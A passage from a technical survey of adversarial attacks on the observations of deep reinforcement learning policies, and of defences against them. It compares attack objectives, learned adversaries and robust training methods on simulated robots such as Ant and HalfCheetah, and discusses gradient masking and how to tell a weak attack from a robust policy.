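where J(x) contains the rates at which the mean action changes with each measurement. At x = s the difference in brackets is zero, so this is one of the objectives for which Zhang and colleagues add random noise to each step. Their method, stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, takes a purely random first step, after which the gradient can guide the search.

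A large change in the action is not always harmful. Suppose a perturbation can raise the force at a knee by 0.4 or lower it by 0.3, and the robot copes with extra force but falls with too little. MAD raises the force because that is the larger change, and the robot keeps walking. *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which still uses MAD as a baseline, describes it as "reward- and cost-agnostic". The paper's comparison also includes attacks that use critics to raise the predicted reward or the predicted safety cost.

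### How much reward a changed action can cost

Zhang and colleagues based MAD on the theorem behind their Atari defence, which limits the reward an attacker can take away. Let D be the largest total variation distance between π(·|s) and π(·|ŝ), over all states and all permitted perturbations. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any set of actions, so it lies between 0 and 1. The theorem states that

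max over s of [V(s) − Ṽ(s)] ≤ 2 · (1 + γ/(1 − γ)²) · R · D

Here V is the expected discounted reward without an attack, Ṽ is the same quantity under the strongest attacker, and R is the largest absolute reward in a single time step.

A rough argument explains why the constant is so large. At each time step, the perturbation changes the policy's action with probability at most D, so the probability that the attacked episode has diverged from the unattacked one after t time steps is at most about tD. After they diverge, the attacked policy can lose up to 2R at every time step. Summing tγᵗ over all time steps gives γ/(1 − γ)², which is 9,900 at γ = 0.99. The argument assumes that a single wrong action can ruin the rest of the episode, but a walking robot can often correct a slightly wrong force at the next time step.

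As with the Atari policies, the constant that multiplies D in the theorem is 19,802R at γ = 0.99. If rewards are never negative, no attack can reduce the return by more than 100R, so the theorem gives a tighter limit only if D is below 100/19,802, or about 0.005. For a single joint with a Gaussian action, D is that small only if no perturbation shifts the mean by more than about 1.3 per cent of the action's standard deviation. If rewards can be positive or negative, the possible loss doubles to 200R and the threshold rises to about 0.01.

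Even policies trained for robustness are far from meeting this threshold. On Walker2d, the KL divergence of SA-PPO, the PPO counterpart of SA-DQN, is proven to be at most 0.098. The standard inequality D ≤ √(KL/2) then gives D ≤ 0.22. With this limit, the theorem allows a loss of about 4,400R, which is 44 times the most the policy could lose. For plain PPO, the KL limit is 31.6, and the inequality gives a limit above 1, which is uninformative because D never exceeds 1.

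The theorem also gives only an upper limit on the loss, while MAD would need a guarantee that a large change in the action distribution causes a large loss. Li and colleagues proved a minimum loss that grows in proportion to the KL divergence, but only for small divergences and for perturbations that the attacker found by following the gradient of the attacked reward itself. MAD follows the gradient of the divergence, so their result does not cover it.

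### A critic fitted for the attack

RS supplies the Q-function that PPO lacks. The policy stays fixed during a test, so the tester can run it, record what happens and fit a new critic to the recordings. The underlying method, Sarsa, takes its name from the data it uses: state, action, reward, next state and next action. The critic learns by minimising

Σ [r + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]² + λ Σ max over â near a of [Q(s, â) − Q(s, a)]²

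The first sum makes the predicted value of an action agree with the reward that followed plus the discounted value of the next action. The second sum, a smoothness penalty with weight λ, discourages large changes in the predicted value when the action changes only slightly, for instance by up to 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. Zhang and colleagues bounded the inner maximum with the same kind of convex relaxation as in SA-DQN.

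The penalty is useful because the critic is a neural network and can make large errors after small changes to its input. Without the penalty, the attacker may find an action that the critic wrongly rates as disastrous, and the robot takes it and keeps walking. After fitting the critic, the attacker uses it in the corrected formula above.

Removing the penalty made the attack much weaker on two of the three plain PPO policies. The attacked reward rose from 779 to 2,757 on Hopper and from 914 to 2,225 on Walker2d. On Humanoid the attack became stronger, and the reward fell from 1,036 to 716. That is lower than the 884 that Zhang and colleagues report under the best attack on this policy in their main results. The Humanoid policy kept at most 14 per cent of its clean reward, compared with the 17 per cent that the main results imply.

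Zhang and colleagues tried several values of λ for each policy and kept the critic that led to the lowest reward. This is reasonable in a search for the worst case. The extra attempts may account for part of RS's lead over MAD, but they are unlikely to explain a gap as large as the one on Walker2d.

The attacks' results differed most on a DDPG policy for InvertedPendulum, in which a cart balances a pole. The policy earned 1,000 points without an attack and the same under random noise, the corrected critic attack, MAD, the combination of RS and MAD, and Sarsa without the smoothness penalty. RS reduced its reward to 92. The combined attack failed even though putting all its weight on the RS part would make it identical to RS.

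RS is not always the strongest attack either. On a DDPG policy for Ant, a four-legged robot, RS lowered the reward from 1,487 to 336, while the corrected critic attack lowered it to 187 and MAD to 180. The critic attack worked well here because DDPG had trained a suitable Q-function. A tester who does not know which objective suits a policy has to run all of them and report the lowest average reward.

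### SA-PPO under the same attacks

SA-PPO adds a penalty to PPO's training loss. For each state the policy visits, the penalty is the largest KL divergence that a perturbation within the budget can cause, which is the quantity MAD maximises. Zhang and colleagues estimated this maximum with noisy gradient steps in one version and bounded it with a convex relaxation in another. They summed the penalty over visited states, but the theorem depends on the maximum over all states. A policy with a low penalty can therefore still change greatly when a rare state is perturbed.

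The next table gives the rewards on Walker2d.

| Policy | Clean | Critic | MAD | RS | RS and MAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain PPO | 4,620 | 4,589 | 4,469 | 914 | 927 |
| SA-PPO (noisy gradient steps) | 4,912 | 5,019 | 4,756 | 2,606 | 2,468 |
| SA-PPO (convex relaxation) | 4,487 | 4,572 | 4,343 | 2,168 | 2,076 |

Under the critic attack and MAD, plain PPO earned slightly more than the convex version of SA-PPO, but under RS it earned less than half as much. The attack's objective therefore affects both how robust each policy looks and which one looks more robust.

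The version trained with noisy gradient steps kept 97 per cent of its clean reward under MAD but only 50 per cent under the combined attack. The MAD result is less informative because the policy was trained to resist that objective. The quality of the RS critic also mattered. When the critic was trained without the smoothness penalty, the Sarsa attack left this policy with 4,777 points, almost as many as it earned without an attack.

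SA-PPO still improved robustness on all three robots. Under the strongest of the five attacks, the version trained with noisy gradient steps kept 40 per cent of its clean reward on Hopper, compared with 23 per cent for plain PPO. On Humanoid it kept 92 per cent, compared with 17 per cent, and its clean reward of 6,624 was also higher than plain PPO's. Zhang and colleagues trained at least 15 policies of each kind per robot, and most SA-PPO policies did better under attack than the plain ones. Training directly under the critic attack left policies with almost no clean reward. The convex version had been more robust on the Atari games, but on all three robots it earned less than the noisy-gradient version under the strongest attack.

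In *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness*, Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues (2025) explain why steadier actions may not be enough. In their example, a traveller can cross a valley by a short, narrow bridge, which is better in clear weather, or a longer, wider one, which is safer in fog. A penalty on changes in the action makes the traveller's steps steadier but gives no reason to choose the wide bridge.

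RS has a related limitation as an attack. Its critic learns from unattacked play, so it estimates the value of each wrong action as if the policy would see true observations from then on. But the attacker will strike again at the next time step, so a stumble that seems harmless may be the best way to set up a later fall. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, trained attackers that account for this and reduced SA-PPO's reward further.

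### Attacking the whole action distribution

PGD also has difficulty with stochastic policies. *Rethinking Adversarial Attacks in Reinforcement Learning from Policy Distribution Perspective* (Duan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard version, in which the attacker draws one action at the true observation and one at the perturbed observation, then tries to increase the squared difference between them. Part of that difference comes from the policy's randomness. Early in the search, this can outweigh the effect of the perturbation, so successive gradient steps may point in opposite directions.

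Their alternative, distribution-aware projected gradient descent (DAPGD), compares the full distributions. It maximises the Bhattacharyya distance:

B = −ln ∫ √( π(a|x) π(a|s) ) da

The integral is 1 when the distributions are identical, which makes the distance zero, and the integral shrinks as they overlap less. As with MAD, the gradient is zero at the true observation, so DAPGD starts from a slightly randomised observation.

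Duan and colleagues tested DAPGD on three tasks in which a simulated racing car reaches goals, drives in circles or presses buttons while avoiding hazards. They trained the policies with TRPO and attacked them with ε = 0.1, using 50 or 100 gradient steps. They compared DAPGD with seven attacks from image classification. The table gives the policy's lowest average reward on each task under DAPGD and under the best rival attack.

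| Task | Clean | Best rival | DAPGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 26.0 | 20.3 | 20.0 |
| Circle | 42.1 | 33.8 | 33.4 |
| Button | 9.1 | 6.5 | 5.4 |

Duan and colleagues report that DAPGD on average reduced the reward by 18.67 per cent more than the best competing attack. Most of this advantage comes from Button, where the reduction was 45 per cent larger. It was about 6.5 per cent larger on Goal and 5 per cent larger on Circle. The difference on Goal is smaller than the variation between repeated experiments.

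On all three tasks, standard PGD with 50 gradient steps lowered the reward less than single-step FGSM did. The step size is a likely explanation. Each step moved a measurement by 2/255, or about 0.008, so 13 steps in the same direction would reach the edge of the budget. If the direction varied at random, 50 steps would typically move the measurement only about 0.055, roughly half as far as FGSM moves it in one step.

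Duan and colleagues also attacked policies that had trained further against 50-step PGD, and report an average advantage of 25.38 per cent over the best rival. They measured each reduction in reward from the reward under 50-step PGD instead of from the clean reward. They give no clean rewards for these policies, so the fraction of clean reward retained under attack is unknown.

DAPGD may also be closer to MAD than its formula suggests. For Gaussian policies with a fixed covariance, the Bhattacharyya distance is one quarter of the KL divergence. Dividing an objective by four does not change the sign of its gradient, so both attacks would take the same steps apart from their random noise. Duan and colleagues found lower rewards with the Bhattacharyya distance than with the KL divergence on Button. With a fixed covariance, that difference could come only from randomness in the attack or the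 episodes. The seven attacks they compared with DAPGD did not include the critic attack or RS, so the experiments do not show how DAPGD compares with attacks that take reward into account.

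## Ant and HalfCheetah against an attacker that plans ahead

The attacks in the previous sections treat each observation separately, but total reward depends on the whole sequence of actions. Choosing the most harmful change at each step may therefore not produce the most harmful sequence. Attackers that learn to plan have done much more damage on two of the simulated robots, Ant and HalfCheetah.

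### One mistake in a hundred time steps

Suppose a robot earns 1 point at each of 100 time steps for as long as it stays upright, and the attacker may mislead it once, at the first step. One false observation makes the robot swing a leg wildly. It loses the point for that step, recovers and finishes with 99. Another makes it put a foot down slightly too far to the left. The robot still earns the point for that step, but it is off balance and falls after the third step, with 3 points.

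MAD maximises the change in the action, so it produces the wild swing. An attacker who minimises the next reward would also choose the swing. An attacker using an accurate critic would choose the misplaced foot, because its Q-value is 3 and the swing's is 99.

An attacker that relies on the critic chooses the wrong attack when it can attack at two time steps. Suppose the wild swing still loses the robot 1 point each time, but the other false observation now makes the robot lean. The policy corrects a single lean at the next step, so the Q-value of leaning is 100. Two leans in a row tip the robot over after the second time step, leaving 2 points. At the first step, the attacker compares 99 for the swing with 100 for the lean and chooses the swing. It chooses the swing again at the second step, so the robot finishes with 98 points, whereas an attacker that plans ahead makes the robot lean twice.

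Attacking every observation can even protect the policy. In *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Observations in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Qiaoben, Ying and colleagues (2021) constructed a small grid in which the best and worst routes pass through the same cell and leave it in the same direction. An attack that makes the preferred action less likely in every cell also makes the policy less likely to follow the worst route, so the attacker would do better to leave the observation in the shared cell unchanged.

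### The attacker's own learning problem

Russo and Proutiere (2019), in *Optimal Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Policies*, showed that finding the best attack on a fixed policy is itself a reinforcement learning problem. The attacker sees the true state s, and its "action" is to choose a false observation ŝ from the permitted set B(s). The policy under test becomes part of the attacker's environment. The next state then follows the probabilities

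P̂(s′|s, ŝ) = Σₐ π(a|ŝ) P(s′|s, a)

where P describes the original environment. The attacker's reward is the policy's reward with the sign reversed. If W(s) is the worst-case value of state s, it satisfies

W(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of Σₐ π(a|ŝ) [ r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′|s, a) W(s′) ]

with the last sum running over the possible next states s′. The W on the right accounts for all the later attacks. Replacing it with V, the value without an attack, gives the best single attack followed by true observations, which is what RS tries to find. Russo and Proutiere describe attacks based on the unattacked policy as a first-order approximation to the best one.

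When there are few states, a computer can solve this equation exactly. But Ant's policy receives 111 measurements, so the attacker has to learn from experience. Zhang and colleagues published the following training loop in 2021.

1. Freeze the policy under test and give the attacker a new neural network with random weights.
2. At each time step, feed the true state s to the attacker's network and draw a perturbation Δ from its output.
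3. Add Δ to s and clip the result to the budget.
4. Let the policy act on this false observation, and note the reward r and the next true state s′.
5. Store s, Δ, −r and s′.
6. After a batch of time steps, update the attacker's network with PPO, so that perturbations followed by low total reward become more likely.
7. Repeat lines 2 to 6 until training ends.

The loop never computes a gradient of the policy, so it works even when the policy's gradients are misleading or unavailable. Once the attacker is trained, each perturbation takes one pass through its network, while ten-step PGD needs ten gradients. Training the attacker takes the most computation, and the tester has to repeat it for every policy.

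### Ant and HalfCheetah run backwards

Zhang and colleagues tested this adversary on policies trained with plain PPO and with SA-PPO, which penalises changes in the action. The budget was 0.15 for both robots. The table gives average rewards over 50 episodes.

| Robot and policy | Clean | MAD | RS | Learned adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, plain PPO | 5,687 | 1,759 | 268 | −872 |
| Ant, SA-PPO | 4,292 | 4,662 | 3,412 | 2,511 |
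| HalfCheetah, plain PPO | 7,117 | 1,836 | 489 | −660 |
| HalfCheetah, SA-PPO | 3,632 | 3,624 | 3,283 | 3,028 |

RS made the plain PPO robots stop moving forward, which left them with a small positive reward. The learned adversary made them move backwards, which earns a negative reward. On Ant, a tester who ran only MAD would have reported a retained fraction of 31 per cent, even though an attacker with the same budget could make the robot move backwards.

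Results vary widely between training runs, so Zhang and colleagues trained 21 policies for each setting. They attacked all 21 with random noise, the critic attack, MAD and RS, ranked them by their lowest reward and kept the median policy. They then attacked only that policy with the learned adversary. This avoids reporting a lucky run, but the chosen policy may not be the median under the learned adversary, which is the strongest attack.

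To attack the chosen policy, Zhang and colleagues trained 30 critics for RS and between 100 and 200 learned adversaries with different training settings, then reported the lowest average reward for each attack. Taking the lowest of many averages slightly exaggerates the damage. If 150 adversaries were equally strong, chance alone would lower the plain PPO figure on Ant by about 160 points. The gap between RS and the learned adversary is 1,140 points, so chance can't explain most of it.

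Zhang and colleagues also trained policies against such an adversary, updating the two in turn, and called the method alternating training with learned adversaries (ATLA). With ATLA alone, the Ant policy's reward fell from 4,894 without an attack to 33 under the strongest one, and the HalfCheetah policy's fell from 5,417 to 2,170. Adding SA-PPO's penalty and a network with memory raised the rewards under attack to 3,765 for Ant and 4,806 for HalfCheetah.

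### A gridworld without a neural network

A policy can be fragile even if it contains no neural network. Zhang and colleagues showed this with a small grid containing a target worth +1 and traps worth −1 each. They computed the best policy exactly and stored it as a table with one move per cell. The attacker could report a cell next to the policy's true one.

Without an attack, the policy walks to the target. Zhang and colleagues found the best attacker by solving the same reversed-reward problem, and it repeatedly sent the policy into a trap. They report the resulting reward as minus infinity. This must be the undiscounted total, because with their discount factor of 0.9 the discounted total cannot fall below −10.

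A table has no gradients, so PGD could not have found this weakness. A smoother network would not remove it either, because neighbouring cells can require different moves. Zhang and colleagues therefore distinguish errors in the network from weaknesses in the policy's plan. They also computed a history-dependent policy with eight internal states, which earned an almost perfect reward against the same attacker. However, that attacker had been fixed in advance, and one designed for the second policy might do more damage.

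### A planner that chooses actions

The adversary of Zhang and colleagues chooses the perturbation directly, so for Ant it must choose 111 numbers per time step, while the robot has only eight joint forces to control. *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) uses this difference in an attack called policy adversarial actor director (PA-AD), which divides the work between a planner and a gradient attack.

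The planner, which they call the director, is a network trained by reinforcement learning. It sees the true state and proposes a harmful target action â. The gradient attack, or actor, then searches for the permitted observation that brings the policy's action closest to the target:

ŝ = the x in B(s) that minimises ‖π(x) − â‖

For a policy that outputs probabilities over a few actions, the planner instead picks a direction to shift those probabilities, and the gradient attack pushes them as far that way as the budget allows. In both versions, the planner receives the reversed reward for the action the policy actually took, so it can learn to avoid targets that the gradient attack cannot reach.

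Sun and colleagues proved that at least one of the best attacks uses only the largest possible shift in each direction, so the planner can ignore smaller shifts. The best planner therefore produces the best attack if the gradient search solves its part exactly, but in practice the search only approximates the solution.

The next table compares PA-AD with the direct adversary of Zhang and colleagues. Here, ATLA refers to the version with memory and SA-PPO's penalty, and PA-ATLA uses the same kind of alternating training, with PA-AD as the attacker.

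| Policy | Ant: clean | Ant: direct | Ant: PA-AD | HalfCheetah: clean | HalfCheetah: direct | HalfCheetah: PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain PPO | 5,687 | −872 | −2,580 | 7,117 | −660 | −356 |
| SA-PPO | 4,292 | 2,511 | −1,296 | 3,632 | 3,028 | 2,512 |
| ATLA | 5,359 | 3,765 | 220 | 6,157 | 5,058 | 2,576 |
| PA-ATLA | 5,469 | 3,694 | 2,986 | 6,289 | 4,872 | 3,840 |

On Ant, SA-PPO and ATLA both did much worse under PA-AD than under the direct adversary. SA-PPO had kept 59 per cent of its clean reward under the direct adversary, but it ran backwards under PA-AD. ATLA's reward fell from 3,765 to 220. ATLA had trained against the direct adversary, so testing it with the same kind of attacker favoured it, just as testing with MAD favours SA-PPO.

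PA-AD did less damage than the direct adversary to the plain PPO policy on HalfCheetah. The gap of about 300 points is too large to be chance variation between episodes. Both methods would reach the same minimum reward if they worked perfectly, so at least PA-AD did not reach it. PA-AD's division of labour also helps less on this robot, which has 17 measurements and six joint forces.

PA-AD helps most with images. Sun and colleagues attacked a DQN policy for Pong with a budget of only 0.0002, training PA-AD and the direct adversary for the same number of steps. The policy scored 21 points without an attack, 20 under the direct adversary and −21 under PA-AD. MinBest, which only discourages the preferred action on each frame, lowered the score to −10. For image inputs, a learned adversary can therefore be much weaker than an attack that does no planning.

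### Learning the worst policy first

Qiaoben and colleagues plan the attack and perturb the observations in separate stages. They first train a "deceptive" policy in the ordinary environment to earn as little reward as possible. They then take ten PGD steps on each observation to make the tested policy's action distribution match the deceptive policy's, as measured by KL divergence.

The first stage does not involve the tested policy or the budget, so a tester could train one deceptive policy and reuse it in many tests. But the deceptive policy can take any action, while the attacker can only cause actions that a small perturbation can produce. If a plan needs ten bad actions in a row and the budget permits only six, the robot may end up somewhere harmless. The deceptive policy cannot learn this from its rewards, as PA-AD's planner would.

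Qiaoben and colleagues attacked the plain PPO policies that Zhang and colleagues had released. Their two-stage attack lowered the average reward to −841 on Ant and −315 on HalfCheetah. When they ran the direct adversary themselves, it lowered the reward to −658 on HalfCheetah, almost the same as in the original paper, but only to −493 on Ant, where the original paper reported −872. On Ant, the two-stage attack therefore looks clearly stronger than the direct adversary if one uses the rerun result, and about equally strong if one uses the original.

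More gradient steps did not always strengthen the attack. On the Atari game Qbert, a DQN policy earned 194 points when the attacker took one gradient step towards the deceptive policy and 14 when it took ten. But a policy trained with A2C, a close relative of A3C, earned 47 points after one step and 301 after ten. Matching the deceptive policy more closely on each frame can fail to lower the total reward.

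### Perturbations that change slowly

An ordinary budget lets the attacker shift a measurement up by the full ε at one time step and down by the full ε at the next. A drifting sensor or a steady wind does not behave like this. Liang, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Game-Theoretic Robust RL Handles Temporally-Coupled Perturbations*, therefore added a second limit. If pₜ is the perturbation at time step t, the attacker must satisfy

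‖pₜ‖ ≤ ε and ‖pₜ₊₁ − pₜ‖ ≤ ε̄

They usually set ε̄ to ε/5. With ε = 0.15 in the maximum norm, a measurement's error can change by at most 0.03 per time step, so going from −0.15 to 0.15 takes at least ten steps. If ε̄ is at least 2ε, the limit on change per step has no effect.

Liang and colleagues trained PA-AD attackers under both limits and used them against several robust policies. Robots controlled by policies trained with WocaR-PPO, the PPO version of WocaR-DQN, tended to fall to one side. Their proposed defence trains a growing collection of policies and attackers against one another. Under the strongest linked attacks on five simulated robots, its average reward was 45 per cent higher than the best earlier method's.

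The second limit only reduces the set of allowed perturbation sequences, so a perfect attacker could never do more damage with it than without it. Yet the attack on a WocaR-PPO policy worked well at ε̄ = 0.02 and became weaker as Liang and colleagues relaxed the second limit. They suggest that good attacks are easier to find when there are fewer options. If so, the attackers with looser limits had not found the most damaging perturbations allowed.

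Two papers from 2026 address the link between time steps in other ways. *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* gives the attacker information about earlier time steps instead of limiting how fast the perturbation may change. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2026) keeps the ordinary budget in its tests but trains the policy with an objective that accounts for successive perturbations.

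### Clean reward and attacked reward in the newest results

In December 2025, Li and colleagues used PPO to train policies to maximise reward under the strongest available attacker, ignoring clean reward. The table gives the clean reward and the lowest average reward under six attacks, including the direct adversary and PA-AD. Each row is the median of 17 trained policies.

| Policy | Ant: clean | Ant: lowest | HalfCheetah: clean | HalfCheetah: lowest |
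|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain PPO | 5,381 | −3,107 | 5,048 | −213 |
| Trained against the strongest attacker | 1,709 | 1,648 | 1,412 | 1,079 |
| SA-PPO | 5,367 | 2,355 | 4,780 | 1,443 |
| RADIAL-PPO | 4,358 | 2,364 | 4,739 | 1,327 |
| WocaR-PPO | 4,069 | 1,830 | 4,723 | 2,270 |
| BAR-PPO | 5,024 | 2,825 | 4,837 | 3,181 |

Training against the strongest attacker produced an Ant policy that kept 96 per cent of its clean reward under attack. But policies trained this way had a clean reward 68 per cent lower than plain PPO's on Ant and 72 per cent lower on HalfCheetah.

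Li and colleagues argue that the conflict comes from the training process. Their theory assumes that permitted perturbations never change which action is best, so one policy can be the best both with and without an attack. The gridworld breaks this assumption because neighbouring cells can need different moves. Even when the assumption holds, gradient training may fail to find that policy. A strong attacker sharply lowers the measured value of every fragile policy, which leaves the robust ones separated by regions of low reward that training has trouble crossing. In an example with two states, about a third of the starting policies ended at a poor solution.

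Their remedy, BAR-PPO, gives weight to clean reward and trains against a weaker attacker that, like MAD, maximises the change in the action distribution. BAR-PPO had the highest reward under attack on both robots, and its clean reward was within 7 per cent of plain PPO's. Its lead on HalfCheetah is well above the variation between episodes. Its lead over SA-PPO on Ant is less certain because SA-PPO's reward under PA-AD varied widely.

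Andam and colleagues published the most recent results in September 2026, but they did not test Ant. Their method, Advis, reweights episodes already collected during training to estimate the reward a worst-case version of the policy would get. It gives more weight to episodes in which the worst-case version would have been likely to take the same actions. The next table gives their HalfCheetah results, with the lowest reward over all the attackers of each kind.

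| Policy | Clean | RS | Direct adversary | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SA-PPO | 4,903 | 3,796 | 3,940 | 3,797 |
| RADIAL-PPO | 4,054 | 4,028 | 4,037 | 4,033 |
| ATLA | 5,401 | 974 | 343 | 447 |
| PA-ATLA | 4,294 | 2,577 | 1,934 | 2,115 |
| WocaR-PPO | 5,666 | 401 | −89 | 51 |
| Advis | 4,781 | 4,119 | 4,282 | 4,111 |

Advis had the highest reward under attack. WocaR-PPO, which was second on HalfCheetah in December 2025, came last. The two sets of figures are not directly comparable, because Andam and colleagues reimplemented every method and used a newer version of the simulator. They also left SA-PPO's penalty out of ATLA and PA-ATLA, which helps explain why both did worse than in the earlier papers.

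The trade-off between clean and attacked reward appears here too. WocaR-PPO and ATLA had the highest clean rewards on HalfCheetah and the lowest rewards under attack. On Hopper, Advis had the highest reward under attack, at 1,569, but its clean reward of 2,600 was the lowest of the six methods.

### When the attacker is badly trained

A learned adversary is trained by the same unreliable process as the policy it attacks, and a poorly trained adversary can only make the policy look more robust than it is. The score of −2,580 on Ant is therefore evidence of fragility however well PA-AD was trained. Advis's 4,111 on HalfCheetah is convincing evidence of robustness only to the extent that the search for attackers was thorough.

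The direct adversary can use any perturbation that RS can, so a perfectly trained one would reduce the policy's reward at least as much as RS does. In the full published results of Zhang and colleagues, RS reduced reward more on 5 of 28 policies. Chance could explain some of these cases, because the gaps are small compared with the variation between episodes.

The 2026 results from Andam and colleagues are harder to dismiss because RS was the strongest attack on 10 of the 18 policies they tested on three robots, even though it does not plan for its own later perturbations. On Walker2d, their PA-ATLA policy earned 4,701 under the strongest direct adversary, 3,736 under PA-AD and 1,624 under RS. Without RS, this policy's apparent reward under attack would have been more than twice as high.

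These failures occurred despite an unusually large search. Each policy faced 2,328 trained attackers: 1,296 for PA-AD, 600 direct adversaries and 432 for RS. Andam and colleagues report that earlier work used between 30 and about 200. They averaged each result over 1,000 episodes, which makes it less likely that the lowest scores were due to chance. The evaluation took about 8,300 processor-hours per robot for six methods.

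They also examined whether a tester could avoid this effort by reusing settings that had worked before. They trained PA-AD with 432 combinations of settings against each of six defences, and found little overlap between the strongest 5 per cent for each defence. Settings that make the attacker strong against one policy may leave it harmless against another, so a new defence can look robust merely because its testers copied the attacker's settings from an earlier paper.

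## Telling a weak attack from a robust policy

A gradient attack, like a badly trained adversary, can fail by stopping before it finds a harmful perturbation. The policy then keeps its reward, as a robust policy would. One warning sign is a single-step attack that does more damage than a multi-step attack with the same budget.

### FGSM beats PGD on three robots

In *Parameter Stress Analysis in Reinforcement Learning*, Ul Abdeen and Jin (2025) trained PPO policies for Walker2d, Hopper and HalfCheetah. They mainly wanted to know which network weights each policy depends on, but they also attacked the policies with FGSM, PGD and the basic iterative method, which is PGD without a random start. Their attack budgets went up to at least 2.0, compared with 0.05 to 0.15 in the earlier robot experiments, though the scales may differ.

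FGSM reduced reward the most. The Walker2d policy earned about 2,000 points without an attack and almost nothing under FGSM at budgets (ε) of 0.5 and above. Under the iterative attacks, its reward levelled off at about 500 from ε = 1.0. The HalfCheetah policy earned about 2,500 points without an attack and still earned about 1,500 at ε = 2.0.

Ul Abdeen and Jin say that FGSM uses the whole budget in one step, while the iterative attacks produce smaller total shifts, partly because of "re-sampling and repeated clipping". Clipping is unlikely to be the cause, because it returns a measurement to the edge of the budget, which is where FGSM puts it too.

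Re-sampling could matter more. The attacker raises the loss −log π(a|x), where a is the policy's action. For a Gaussian policy with a fixed covariance, the gradient of this loss at the true observation is

J(s)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (μ(s) − a)

If a is the mean action μ(s), the gradient is zero and FGSM changes nothing. FGSM did a great deal of damage, so a was presumably drawn at random from the policy, and the direction of the step depends on that draw. If an attacker draws a new action at every gradient step, the steps may keep reversing direction, much like the problem Duan and colleagues described. Ten steps of ε/10 in random directions typically move a measurement about 0.32ε from its true value, while FGSM moves it by the full ε.

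The step size may also be the cause, but ul Abdeen and Jin give neither the size nor the number of their gradient steps. For example, ten steps of 0.1 can move a measurement by at most 1.0, so raising the budget above 1.0 would make no difference. A fixed step size would therefore make the reward level off, as it did on Walker2d. Ul Abdeen and Jin suggest that the HalfCheetah network contains robust weights, or even "antifragile" ones that help it under stress, but the reward would also stay high if the attack had stopped making progress.

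Multi-step attacks sometimes do more damage than FGSM. *Real-Time Evaluation of Autonomous Systems under Adversarial Attacks* (2026) found that PGD did substantially more damage than FGSM to every type of driving policy it tested. At complex intersections, PGD increased the error in the car's final position by nearly 8 metres.

### Recording the loss as well as the reward

With the same budget and objective, a well-run multi-step attack should reach at least as high a loss as FGSM. The attacker can guarantee this by adding FGSM's perturbation to the candidates and keeping the one with the highest loss. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) therefore treats a single-step attack that beats an iterative one as a sign that the iterative search is stuck at a local optimum.

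An attack on an image classifier succeeds if the label is wrong. For a policy, a higher loss can go with a higher reward. Suppose a driving policy prefers to brake before an obstacle. FGSM lowers the probability of braking to 0.4 and makes the car more likely to accelerate. PGD lowers it to 0.1 but makes the car more likely to steer safely around the obstacle. The loss is the negative log-probability of braking, which is −ln 0.4 ≈ 0.92 under FGSM and −ln 0.1 ≈ 2.30 under PGD. PGD raises the loss more, but FGSM causes more crashes.

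*Gimitest* (2026) points out that the objective also assumes the policy's preferred action is the best one. When another action is better, making the preferred action less likely can increase the reward.

FGSM can therefore reduce reward more than PGD either because PGD optimised poorly or because the objective does not track reward. To distinguish these explanations, the tester saves the true observations from an unattacked episode, runs both attacks on each one with the same action a in the objective, and compares the final losses. Losses from separately attacked episodes are harder to compare because the two attacks lead the robot into different states.

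If PGD often ends with a lower loss than FGSM, the optimisation has failed, and the tester should change the step size, add restarts or keep the best candidate. If PGD's loss is higher on nearly every observation but the policy still earns more under PGD, the problem is the objective. More gradient steps may not help, and an objective based on future reward, such as RS, is a better choice. Ul Abdeen and Jin report rewards but no losses, so their results fit either explanation.

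*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) re-examined thirteen defences for classifiers and separated the choice of loss from the choice of optimisation method. In most cases, the attackers built a loss that gradient descent could optimise, chose a method for optimising it, and repeated both steps as they learned from failed attempts.

### Gradient masking

A search can also fail because of gradient masking, a property of the network in which harmful perturbations exist but the gradients don't lead the attacker to them. *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (2018) attributes it to gradients that are too small, too noisy, or pointed in the wrong direction. One of its examples is a staircase function, which is flat almost everywhere, so its gradient doesn't show where the next step is.

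Saturated outputs can have this effect. Suppose a policy chooses between two actions with a softmax, and the preferred action's score is 20 higher than the other's. Single-precision arithmetic then rounds the preferred action's probability to exactly 1, and the part of the gradient that would lower its score disappears. If the gap is more than about 104, the other action's probability also rounds to zero and the attacker has no gradient. The attacker can avoid this by working with the difference between the two scores instead of the probabilities.

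A hard argmax outputs only the index of the best action, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. Huang and colleagues therefore needed a softmax to attack DQN policies.

Some input filters also remove the gradient. A filter that rounds every pixel to one of 16 levels has a derivative of zero almost everywhere, but a perturbation can still push a pixel from one level to the next. Athalye and colleagues attack such systems by using the real filter in the forward pass and a smooth approximation of it in the backward pass, where they compute the gradient.

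A network can learn to mask its gradients. Gomes (2022), in *Measuring the False Sense of Security*, trained an image classifier against FGSM, a single-step attack, with a budget of 16/255. The classifier correctly labelled 71 per cent of unaltered test images, 88.5 per cent of those altered by FGSM, and none of those altered by PGD, a multi-step attack. A policy trained only against single-step attacks could look robust for the same reason.

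Gomes also looked for a way to measure masking with little computation, and found that the similarity between the directions of the FGSM and PGD perturbations was among the best indicators. On a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular, the similarity was 0.07 for the FGSM-trained network and 0.72 for one trained with PGD at 8/255. But it was 0.06 for an ordinary network with no defence, which PGD also defeated completely. A low value therefore doesn't show that a network is masking its gradients.

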